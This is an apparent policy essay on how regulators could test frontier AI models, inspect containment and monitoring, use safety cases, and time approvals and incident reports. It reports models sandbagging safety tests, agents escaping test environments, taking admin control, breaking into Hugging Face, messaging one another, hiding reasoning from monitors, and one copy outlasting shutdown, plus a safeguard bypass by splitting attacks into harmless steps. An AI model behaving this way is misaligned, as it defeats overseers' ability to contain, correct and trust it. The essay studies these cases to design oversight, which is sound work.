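A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do worse, as China's newest safety framework warns. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) notes that the latest International AI Safety Report cites evidence of models underperforming during safety tests. Testers can make the tasks more realistic, search transcripts for remarks about being tested, and report what they find. But NAAIMES acknowledges that a model may notice a test without mentioning it, and that researchers have no settled way to measure this yet.

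This is the testers' weakest reply. The weakness affects decisions to pass a model more than decisions to block one, because a model can look harmless by failing deliberately. A successful attack is evidence of ability whether or not the model knew it was being tested.

### What a regulator could adopt now

Some of the procedure is now fairly standard. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which the international network had agreed by February 2026, although NIST (2026) calls the consensus preliminary. For example, members agree that evaluators should state their purpose in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and give estimates of uncertainty. They left five questions open, including whether evaluations should use risk models.

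NAAIMES turned much of this into detailed instructions in July 2026. Its guide covers automated tests that use existing questions and have a program or another model mark the answers. It doesn't cover building new tests, interpreting results, trials with human participants, tests of safeguards or tests of AI agents, although NAAIMES says many of the practices also apply to agent tests. The guide therefore doesn't cover the two most informative examples here, the simulated network and the biology trial.

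The network is working on shared methods for evaluating agents. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes a joint exercise that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

| Part of the procedure | What a regulator could require now | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and tasks | A written purpose and a reason for each choice of test | Which tasks best predict real harm |
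| Human baseline | A comparison with people where the purpose calls for one | How to get timely evidence from long tasks and laboratory work |
| Elicitation | Separate questions for tuning and final scoring, and a record of what the testers tried | How much effort is enough |
| Scoring | Repeated runs, checks on automatic marking, and full logs | How to test agents and complete AI systems |
| Reporting | Margins of error, settings and known limits | How much to publish about dangerous abilities |

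An agency that already audits clinical trials or engineering tests could add the middle column to its guidelines and hire a few specialists to check compliance, which would be a modest enlargement. The EU's Code of Practice already requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results hold outside the test. China isn't a member of the network, but its World Internet Conference also calls for countries to coordinate tests so that they produce comparable evidence.

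These requirements would let a regulator reject a report that omitted the test settings or gave a success rate from ten runs without a confidence interval. They would help less if a developer thoroughly documented a test it had put little effort into. To recognise that the testers had stopped too early, the regulator would need someone who has tried to get a frontier model to do the same kind of task, and enough access to the model to try again.

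## Checking safeguards and containment

If a model scores low on a thorough dangerous-capability test, a regulator has some reason to accept it regardless of how well its developer controls it, because the model probably couldn't do much harm even if every safeguard failed. If it scores high, acceptance depends on the developer's control measures, and somebody has to check whether they work.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model with "Critical" capability, it requires sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. A regulator who waited for the launch documents would check such a model's containment too late, since staff might have been running it for months.

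### What an inspector would ask

| Control measure | What an inspector asks | Evidence that would answer the question |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters | How well do the filters hold up against a determined user? | Results from outside testers who tried to defeat them on the version customers get, with a record of the effort they spent |
| Limits on access | Who can use the model with fewer safeguards, and who approved it? | A current list of users that matches the access logs |
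| Protection of the weights | Who could copy the files, and would anyone notice? | Storage locations, permissions, and the report of a simulated theft |
| Isolation of test environments | What can a model reach from inside, including through shared services? | Network settings read from the running system, and results of recent attempts to break out |
| Monitoring | How much of the model's activity do monitors cover, and how much misbehaviour do they catch? | Coverage figures, tests with known incidents, and a log of what staff did about each alert |
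| Ability to stop the model | Who can stop it at night, and how long until every copy has stopped? | An unannounced drill with timings and an inventory of copies |

An auditor of ordinary computer systems could do much of this checking. Comparing a list of permissions with the logs is routine, and assessors under China's filing standard already inspect servers, virtual networks and access lists. Filters and monitoring are harder to inspect because the inspector must judge whether the developer's tests were difficult enough.

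OpenAI's monitoring is an example of what inspectors could check. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes automated classifiers that examine a model's activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even if everyone met these targets, a dangerous run could continue for about an hour after the system first flagged it. An inspector could compare the targets with the timestamps of past alerts. Inspectors would also need to check regularly how much activity is monitored, because monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, and a developer in a hurry might be tempted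 to monitor less.

A developer can test whether a monitor catches misbehaviour by replaying old incidents. OpenAI did this with a small set of situations in which a model had previously taken actions its users wouldn't have wanted. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. An inspector would want to judge the severity independently and to know how many incidents the company replayed. A monitor that caught all of 20 replayed incidents could still, at 95% confidence, miss up to 14% of similar ones. Replaying old incidents also provides little evidence about whether the monitor would catch a new kind of misbehaviour.

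Good results for one model may not apply to the next. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra produced misaligned outcomes in 3.4% of cases on an internal benchmark, down from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* points out that Astra's written reasoning was also harder to monitor. In tests of its ability to evade oversight, the model began to recognise that it was being watched and altered its explanations. David Robinson, who used to lead the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, warns in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* that models may behave well on alignment tests only because they recognise the tests. An inspector should therefore ask for new monitoring results with each major model, and for the developer's estimate of how often the model noticed it was being tested.

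### Hired attackers

A bank can have excellent security policies and still fail to notice an intruder. Since 2014, British financial regulators have used a scheme called CBEST, in which hired specialists attack a firm's real systems. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, regulators can request a test as part of normal supervision or after an incident, and a firm can also ask for one.

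The regulator starts by naming the services whose failure would matter most. The bank proposes which of the underlying systems to test, and it agrees with the regulator on what the attackers should try to achieve. The bank then hires two independent companies from an accredited list. One studies who might plausibly attack the bank and writes the scenarios, and the other carries out the attack. Only a small group inside the bank knows about the test, so its defenders react as they would to a real intruder. That group can halt the attack if it threatens to damage a system or disrupt a service.

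Afterwards the regulator reads the findings and an assessment of how well the bank detected and responded to the attack, then supervises the repairs. The reports leave out technical details such as system names. But under the regulators' model contract clauses, the bank must hand over every draft on request, which makes it harder to soften a finding unnoticed. The regulator's team includes cyber specialists, who have to understand the attack but don't have to carry it out. British regulators also publish lessons for the whole industry, most recently in the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025).

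The EU's framework, TIBER-EU, has the same basic structure. Specialists study the likely attackers, testers imitate them on live systems, and the financial authorities oversee the exercise. A bank that operates in several countries can arrange a joint test if the authorities agree. Joint tests would be useful for AI developers too, since the same company may answer to regulators in Brussels, Sacramento and London.

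CBEST's method would work well for testing how model weights are protected, because weights are valuable files on a company network and CBEST's accredited firms already know how to imitate a thief or a dishonest employee. The Bank of England also stresses the value of simulating attackers who start inside the network with extensive privileges, because defences may be weaker there than at the edge. These simulations are relevant to containment, since an AI agent in a test environment also starts inside the network.

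However, the method depends on hired testers being able to imitate the likely attacker, and on that attacker staying much the same over the next year. Neither is a safe assumption when the attacker is a frontier model trying to leave its own test environment. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* gives 9 to 12 months as the average length of a CBEST project. OpenAI decided to cancel the next version of GPT-6 Astra less than a month after releasing it. A slow test would still have some value, since a test environment may outlast several models, but each new model could be a stronger attacker than the one the testers planned for.

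OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes using teams of the company's strongest models as attackers that try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. An outside firm could run the same tests only if the developer gave it access to those models.

Testing whether a model respects its limits would also need a new way to stay within the law. CBEST testers must have permission to attack every system in scope, or they may break the Computer Misuse Act. Human testers can be trusted to stay within that scope, but testers can't assume the model will, because that is what they are testing. If it reaches a system outside the scope, that system's owner has given no permission.

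A commentator quoted by Professional Security calls CBEST tests "limited point in time assessments". He notes that attackers' tactics succeeded 469 times across 13 of them, or about 36 times per test, and recommends combining the tests with automated checks that run all year. That advice seems even more apt for AI developers, because their systems and models both change constantly.

### What failed in the summer of 2026

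The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards to measure what they could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the model mainly responsible, an internal research model, as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were supposed to have no direct internet access, but they could get software through a shared internal service. They found previously unknown flaws in that service and used it to reach the internet and leave one another messages.

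The table follows the dates in OpenAI's technical report. The last column gives the kind of inspection that might have revealed each problem.

| Date | What happened | What might have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the shared service. Around the same time, an internal team saw forbidden internet use. | Network logs and staff reports |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cyber evaluation but advised that they did not need to stop the run. | The alert log, with the reason for continuing |
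| 5–7 July | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. They shut it down, blocked the known routes, and resumed cyber evaluations two days later. | The record of who approved the restart and on what evidence |
| 8–13 July | Agents got out through another unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face. | Possibly an attack test, but no checklist |
| 20–29 July | OpenAI shut down the model and its relatives. It found one last copy six days after the others had reportedly stopped. | A timed drill and an inventory of copies |

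A routine inspection could thus have found a good deal, though not the flaws themselves, which even the service's maker hadn't known about. Checking the configuration would have shown that many separate test runs used the same login to one shared service and depended on that service for their isolation. An inspector who read the logs in early July would have learned that agents had already been outside containment.

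Staff's handling of the information was the harder problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Even after 5 July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages. An inspector might have found this weakness beforehand by asking which events require staff to stop a test and who decides. OpenAI has since begun writing such rules.

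Periodic visits can easily miss an incident. Forty-six days passed between the first known internet access through the shared service and the start of the Hugging Face break-in on 11 July. An inspector making one visit a year on a random date would have had about a 13% chance of arriving in that period, and one visiting every three months about a 50% chance. For the two weeks after the 27 June alert, the chances fall to about 4% and 15%. Inspections would therefore work much better if the developer had to report a serious alert to the inspector immediately and couldn't restart the test before explaining what had changed. CBEST's regulators already receive immediate notice of problems that matter to their work.

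OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That is encouraging, but the company made the estimate knowing what to look for. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the outside investigation, by METR and Redwood Research, to the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the decision in June not to stop the run and the slow shutdown afterwards, which are probably what an inspector would most want to understand.

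Anthropic's incidents were simpler in one respect, because its models breached the three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and inspectors are good at finding misconfigurations. They can compare the written description of a test environment with what the running environment can reach, without understanding the model. But someone would have to repeat the comparison whenever the settings changed, so most of these checks would have to be automated, and inspectors would test whether the automated checks work.

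Containment can fail again even after a strong response to an incident. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its research environments. In September, an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot, and the company paused its most capable models again. By November, it had decided to train frontier models with no live internet access and to stop relying on isolation alone.

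Lawmakers and companies were slower to propose checks on test environments than audits of finished models. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, written in September, criticizes both the Senate's draft bill and the companies' proposals for not covering the design of test environments or the rules for running dangerous tests. It cites the security researcher Dan Guido, who called the Hugging Face attack "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

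### Public testers need containment too

A government that tests dangerous capabilities also has to turn off safeguards. The UK's AISI reported that 10 of 122 of its own test runs, about 8%, included unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI ran each version of Mythos ten times on its simulated corporate network. If a regulator's set-up had the same 8% failure rate and each run were independent, a series of ten runs would have about a 57% chance of including at least one unsanctioned action.

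Capability tests are also riskier than ordinary use. In preliminary experiments after the July attack, OpenAI found that running its models with the instructions and software that customers get could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level. A tester who wants the model's best performance often has to do without some of those protections, so containment matters most when the regulator runs the model.

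A regulator that runs such tests therefore also needs everything listed in the inspector's table. In particular, it needs someone outside the test team who can stop a run, and a way to warn the owner of any system the model reaches. If its own test caused an escape, the regulator would be in an awkward position when penalising a developer for one soon afterwards.

Regulators could avoid some of the work by running tests on the developer's computers, as in bank regulation, where hired firms attack a bank's own systems. The developer would then be responsible for containment. But the regulator would be relying on the environment it is supposed to check, so it should at least inspect that environment before running a dangerous test there.

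### Safety cases

Nuclear regulators cannot test a reactor by making it melt down, so they rely heavily on written argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

In Britain, the company that runs a reactor writes its safety case. The case lists the faults that could release radiation, describes the barriers against each one, and supports its claims with calculations, equipment tests and limits on how staff may operate the plant. The company designs and runs those tests. Specialists at the Office for Nuclear Regulation read the case, challenge its assumptions and inspect the site. They can withhold permission to start the reactor, or to restart it after a long shutdown. The company must update the case when it changes the plant.

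This arrangement suits AI in one important way, because it can combine very different kinds of evidence. A developer could support a claim that a training run won't harm anyone outside the company by arguing that the model can't reach outside systems, that monitors would notice if it did, and that staff would stop it in time. The regulator could then concentrate on the weakest of these three arguments.

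The problem arises when the developer combines the claims. Suppose each of the three barriers fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But if whatever defeats one barrier also defeats the others, all three could fail together as often as one time in ten.

Nuclear engineers deal with this problem by looking for shared causes of failure, such as a flood that disables both the main pump and its backup. Unlike a pump, a model may try to get past its safeguards, and one that is clever enough to leave its test environment may also be clever enough to mislead its monitor. OpenAI found that the models in its July evaluations sometimes tried to hide from the evaluator how they had got an answer. These attempts were easy to see in the models' written reasoning, but Astra's reasoning is already harder to monitor.

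A nuclear safety case also depends on engineers knowing, before the plant starts, most of the ways it can fail, but AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

The idea of safety cases for AI predates the incidents. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, the documentation would be good enough to count as a safety case.

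Many of the proposed measures respond to what went wrong in July. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists records that nobody can alter, repeated attacks on the test environment using models from the training run, and an alert system that automatically pauses a run. Developers would also track whether models recognise tests and set limits that block further training. Senior leaders would have to approve each run, and staff would record any dissent. An inspector could check most of these items today. But the guidelines cover only this type of training, so applying them to a model that employees already use or customers can buy would need a separate argument.

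In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the proposal as far better than current practice but writes that no one knows how to make such a safety case. He doubts that following every guideline would amount to one for a sufficiently advanced model. He worries that developers will list the risks they can think of and treat the list as complete. He would also count an attempted escape as an incident even if the containment held. This seems right, since failed attempts in May were among the earliest warnings at OpenAI.

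OpenAI concedes much of this. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that the complexity of each new generation of models makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. In June, Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* made a similar complaint about the US government's review of new models. It said that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what safety standard a developer had to meet, so officials had little basis for approving a model.

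The objection is strongest against using a safety case to approve a model. A regulator can reject a bad safety case without a complete theory of AI safety. If OpenAI had submitted one in early July claiming that its test environment was isolated, the alert of 27 June would have been enough reason to reject it. Safety cases could therefore be useful well before anyone agrees on what a good one contains, provided that an outsider with access to the logs reads them.

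At OpenAI, the people who read safety cases are still mainly colleagues of those who write them. In November, the company wrote that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board. Under a nuclear-style system, these readers would help prepare the case, and a regulator would judge it. California's SB 53 moves partway towards that division of labour by letting government bodies verify what developers disclose. But Singer, Bateman and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

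InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports on the latest proposal from OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. They want companies across the industry to prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

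The thresholds would rest partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers can calculate it with few resources, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds and what governments would do, so for now each developer would decide when it needs a safety case and whether the case is good enough.

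## Deciding on the result and acting after release

If developers shouldn't make this decision alone, a law has to set out what happens when a regulator disagrees with them. Under *approval regulation*, a company can't sell a product until the regulator has accepted the evidence for it. Under *supervision*, the regulator monitors the company continuously and can step in, but doesn't approve each product. The choice matters most when the regulator is slow or undecided, because only under supervision can the model go on sale in the meantime.

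### Whether a medicines-style veto would fit

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines proposals to license frontier models the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses medicines. It defines approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a veto.

Each part strengthens the other. The veto gives the agency a reason to dictate how companies run their tests. The agency usually wants more proof than the company would, so the company tests more than it otherwise would. A drug company that expects to need approval for its next product also has a reason to behave well with its current one. That incentive should work on AI developers too, since they release new models far more often than drug companies release new drugs.

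But the arrangement relies on a definable product, and a model is harder to define than a medicine. Every pill of a drug contains the same molecule, but developers and their customers can train a model further or connect it to new software, and either change can make it more dangerous. These changes also make evidence harder to combine. Doctors can pool the experience of thousands of patients who took the same drug, but regulators may learn little about the risks of one version of a model from an incident with another. A regulator could reduce the problem by approving a particular version with particular tools and safeguards, as long as it also set a rule for when the approval lapses.

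The regulator must also be able to measure the risk. Drug reviewers know that many medicines strain the liver, and they have established ways to measure the damage. Carpenter and Ezell see no comparable indicators of catastrophic risk from AI. They liken red-teaming to the stress tests that regulators run on banks, which cover only the scenarios somebody has thought of. The tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

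Measurement has since improved, though unevenly. Testers can now run the same simulated cyberattack on every new model, but the best trial in biology was too small to rule out a substantial effect. In tests for loss of control, they can't yet tell whether a model is behaving well because it recognises the test.

Drug regulators often accept indirect evidence too. In some fields they approve most new medicines based on a stand-in, such as a shrinking tumour, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. A capability test is also a stand-in. Researchers can later check tumour sizes against deaths, but nobody can wait for a series of AI catastrophes to check which tests predicted them.

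The assumption that a developer's conduct can be observed fits AI worst. A drug trial involves hospitals, patients and outside statisticians, so a company can hardly run one in secret, but an AI developer can train a model, test it and use it internally without any outsider noticing. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the owners of large data centres could detect a big training run, and that its cost may keep the number of developers manageable. This would help a regulator learn that a model exists, but not what the developer is doing with it. The summer's break-ins happened during this stage of internal training, testing and use.

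Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval regulation may not exist yet but could develop. American drug law developed gradually. It began in 1906 with the power to inspect medicines already on sale and remove them. Review before sale followed in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Developers might move to countries with weaker rules, but it is mildly reassuring that European drug regulators moved towards the stricter American standards. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning gradually has a serious problem, because the first catastrophe might leave the world in conditions that are hard to escape.

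### Whether supervision would act in time

Wills wants governments to begin with supervision, because officials don't yet know enough to write detailed rules. A statute would forbid developers from training models above a certain size unless they accepted supervision. Officials would first collect regular reports and spread good safety practices among companies. They could handle small problems with informal advice and save their stronger powers for serious risks. Developers who shared information freely could expect lighter treatment.

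Wills points out that governments already supervise aviation, nuclear power and medicines, where companies also know more than officials about a complex technology that can do serious harm. These comparisons are good evidence for continuous contact with companies but weaker evidence that supervision is enough, because companies in all three industries also need permission before an aircraft enters service, a reactor starts or a drug goes on sale. Banking, where supervision began, is closer to what he proposes, but it requires a large staff. Carpenter and Ezell report that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

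Wills acknowledges that supervisors can become too deferential to companies that pay much higher salaries, and that wide discretion can lead to arbitrary decisions. A more basic objection is that a supervisor without a veto may act too late. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, made this objection to the June executive order in TAG24's *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with new executive order*. He said the government must be able to block systems that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. Without that power, officials who find a danger shortly before launch can only ask the developer to wait.

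Wills largely avoids the objection by letting supervisors delay a release or revoke a licence. The effect of these powers then depends on how much evidence supervisors need before using them. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A high capability score and mediocre safeguards might never meet that standard, because nobody could show that an attack was about to happen.

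The American AI Security Act, which two members of the House introduced on 10 November, comes closer to an approval requirement. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days to test for serious cyber threats and for help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline.

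That exception protects companies from officials who block a model by never deciding, but it would also let untested models through if there were a backlog. A better rule would give the exception only to models that scored low on a quick first test of dangerous capabilities, and make the others wait for a decision.

Governments could require approval at a few points where a mistake would be hard to undo, such as releasing a model that crosses a capability threshold or publishing its weights, and supervise the rest of a developer's work. This combination also suits what regulators can currently measure, because they would have to give a formal verdict only where a test exists.

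### What a decision rule needs

A regulator needs to set the threshold before it sees the score. Otherwise officials could lower it for a company they dislike or raise it for one they favour. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, calls the White House's unpublished framework for voluntary reviews a de facto licensing system. The government has a role in choosing who gets early access to a model, and Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warns of "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). Officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish the level of ability that triggers a restriction.

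The rule also has to specify how to treat uncertainty. If the threshold is a 20% success rate and a model scores 15% in a small test, its true rate may well be above 20%. A cautious regulator would treat the model as dangerous unless the whole margin of error fell below the threshold. The developer could then pay for more test runs to narrow the margin, which puts the burden of reducing uncertainty on the party that wants to release the model.

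If outright refusal is the only alternative to approval, officials will be reluctant to use it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that a regulator who isn't satisfied could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training of the model. It could also limit release to selected customers. The executive order takes a version of this last approach by letting the government help choose the "trusted partners" who get a model first. But the order gives no criteria for choosing them, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes.

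The Commerce Department had no such list when it took export action against Mythos and Fable in June 2026. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the department acted after researchers found that people could get around the models' safeguards. A requirement to repair the safeguards might have been enough.

Developers need a right to a quick appeal. Anthropic sued after the Defense Department labelled it a supply-chain risk shortly before the Mythos preview came out in April, and the case was still unresolved in June. Winning a case does little for a developer if its model is already out of date. A small technical panel with security clearances could review the evidence within, say, ten days, while the restriction stayed in place. Developers will appeal only against decisions they dislike, so the panel should also hear appeals from government testers who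 think the regulator wrongly let a model through.

### A 30-day review, worked through

Suppose a regulator has published this rule, with invented figures. A model counts as dangerous if it completes a simulated attack on a company network in at least 20% of runs. To release such a model to everyone, the developer must show that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass its safeguards succeed, or fewer than 10% for a release to approved customers. The regulator applies each limit to the upper end of the measured rate's 95% interval.

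By day 10, the model has completed the attack in 12 of 20 runs, or 60%. The interval runs from 36% to 81%, so even its lower end is above the threshold.

By day 18, outside testers have tried 200 times to get the version customers would use to help with an attack. The safeguards have stopped 190 of these attempts. The observed failure rate is therefore 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 9%. A 9% rate is just low enough for approved customers but far too high for the public.

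The testers then look at the ten failures and find that eight used the same trick of splitting the attack into steps that looked harmless. The developer fixes this weakness by day 24. The testers finish 200 new attempts on day 28, and two succeed, so the true failure rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

On day 30, the regulator allows release to approved customers only. It requires the developer to verify customers' identities, close the account of anyone who keeps attacking the safeguards, and report any new way around the safeguards. The permission lapses after 90 days unless the developer renews it. To qualify for general release, the developer would need about 370 new attempts with no failures.

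Refusal would have kept the model from people who could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own networks. General release would have made it available to attackers who can open new accounts and keep trying, and a 1% limit is tolerable only if the developer detects them quickly. If the developer had wanted to publish the weights, the 190 successful defences would have been almost irrelevant, and the capability result alone would have justified refusal.

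The schedule in this case works because the repair took only six days. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that on 30 November, Anthropic postponed the release of its newest model by six weeks because the classifiers that detect misuse were not yet good enough. A six-week repair that began on day 18 would end on day 60, the last day the American AI Security Act allows. The NSA could recommend the repair, but nobody would have time to check it before the deadline. A law could solve this by not counting the days the developer spends on repairs.

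### Thirty days and a seven-week lead

Whether 30 days is long depends on how quickly competitors catch up. The research group Epoch AI found that the lead on its index of model capability changed hands about every seven weeks between February 2024 and June 2026. The table compares that seven-week interval with several possible delays.

| Delay before release | Where the figure comes from | Share of a seven-week lead |
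|---|---|---|
| 14 days | What the industry reportedly wanted in the executive order | 29% |
| 30 days | The maximum in the executive order | 61% |
| 42 days | Anthropic's delay of its own model | 86% |
| 60 days | The American AI Security Act, with its extension | 122% |
| 90 days | An earlier draft of the executive order | 184% |

A 30-day review therefore takes up about three-fifths of a typical 49-day lead. If only the leading developer submits to review, its lead shrinks to 19 days, but the lead stays at 49 days if all its competitors also wait. A voluntary review thus puts the most cautious company at a disadvantage, while a mandatory one mostly delays the benefits of new models for customers. A mandatory review would still give foreign developers outside its reach a chance to catch up.

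These figures probably exaggerate the commercial cost, because holding the top place on an index isn't the same as making sales, and a government review can run alongside the developer's own tests. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is generally wary of new regulation but considers short delays for safety testing a reasonable compromise.

Competition can still lead a developer to submit an unfinished model to start the clock early, or to present a major advance as a small update. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls his company's delays costly and has suggested that it won't simply let competitors pass it. He would like Congress to empower the government's testing centre to decide when developers must pause. An amendment proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives would instead exempt companies from antitrust law when they agree to delay a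 release to reduce AI security risks. Such an agreement would remove the disadvantage to the first company to wait, but the companies would also decide how long to wait.

Security specialists disagree about whether testers can finish in 30 days. In SC Media's *Trump executive order on AI calls for voluntary 30-day review period*, Klaas Meinke of the security company Hadrian says they can, because biological weapons and hacking are known categories of risk. His argument is more convincing for hacking than for biology, where the trial with novices lasted eight weeks.

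The queue matters as much as the length of each review. If five developers each submit a new model every two months, the regulator receives 30 models a year. If each review takes 30 days, the regulator must handle an average of about 2.5 at once to keep up. A team that can handle only two will finish about 24 a year and fall behind by six. If developers also resubmit every model three times after modifying it, the regulator receives 120 submissions a year and needs to handle about ten at once.

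Submissions may also come close together. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and OpenAI began the limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, so 30-day reviews before those dates would have overlapped for 13 days. A regulator would need spare capacity or a rule for which model to review first. The rule should prioritise the more dangerous model, regardless of pressure from developers.

### When to test again

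The American AI Security Act would require a new review after "substantial modifications". The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill, would define a "material modification", according to Rep. Obernolte's office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Diana Kelley of Noma Security told SC Media that the risks grow after release, especially when companies connect a model to agents, internal data or critical infrastructure. A useful rule would therefore cover changes to the model's surroundings, such as these new connections, as well as changes to the model itself.

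| What changes | What the regulator should repeat |
|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further | A short capability test, then the full one if the score rises |
| The model gets new tools, wider permissions or much more computing power per task | Capability tests with those additions |
| The developer changes the filters, or someone publishes a way around them | Safeguard tests |
| The developer moves from selected customers to the public, or plans to publish the weights | The decision itself, under the stricter standard |
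| Nothing, but six months have passed | A capability test with the best current tools and methods |

The short tests would keep the queue manageable. The regulator should compare each new version with the last one that went through a full review, not with the version before it. Otherwise a developer could make ten small changes, none of which required a new test, and end up with a very different model.

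Internal use may warrant a separate decision. Anthropic plans to experiment with a two-week delay before it uses a frontier model to train future ones. Lorica thinks evaluating internal models before such use is practical in principle, but doubts that a developer's own assessment would be enough.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, a bad result in a later test comes too late to withdraw the model. While a developer hosts a model, it can close an account, or repair a filter or switch the model off for every customer at once. After publication, a regulator can order websites to remove the files but can't find or erase the copies people have made. Users can also train away the refusals, and better tools may make the old model more dangerous every year. A regulator should therefore leave a wider margin below the threshold for open models. It could also ask the developer to host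 the model for a few months first, so that testers can study it while withdrawal is still possible.

Conditions attached to an approval are easy to neglect. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies (31%). This is a good reason to make permissions expire automatically, so that the developer has to return to the regulator with its evidence.

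### Reports of incidents

Tests will miss some dangers, so regulators also need developers to tell them when something goes wrong. According to The Paypers, a payments-industry news site, New York will require large developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours starting in January 2027, while California allows 15 days. California's limit drops to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

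The difference could have mattered in OpenAI's July incident. Staff discovered on 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal service. If both laws had required OpenAI to report this, New York's deadline would have been 8 July, three days before the agents began to break into Hugging Face, and California's ordinary deadline would have been 20 July, a week after the attack ended. But the discovery might not have counted as a critical incident under either law, so a lower threshold for reporting may help more than a shorter deadline.

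With a very short deadline, staff may have to report while they are still trying to stop the model and before they know what happened. Requiring a brief first notice within 72 hours and a full account after 15 days would provide early warning and leave time to investigate.

State penalties are small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and California up to $1 million per violation. Even a company just above the states' revenue threshold takes in $1 million in less than a day. A bill in the U.S. Senate would impose a much larger penalty, at least $1 million a day, on developers who deploy an advanced system without meeting the bill's requirements, which include handing over details of the system's training. At that rate, skipping a 30-day wait would cost at least $30 million. Even that might not deter a large developer with a valuable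 lead, so the power to suspend a model probably matters more than the fine.

A report helps only if the regulator can act on it. Someone has to read it the day it arrives, including at weekends, and work out whether the model is still causing harm. Singer and colleagues list how reports are sorted among the early choices that will shape how well California's law works. The regulator then needs a record of which versions are in use and where, and a tester who can try to reproduce the behaviour on that model and on competitors' models with similar weaknesses. It must be able to warn victims and other developers without publishing details that would help someone carry out another attack. It also needs the legal power to order a repair, restrict access or stop the model while it investigates.

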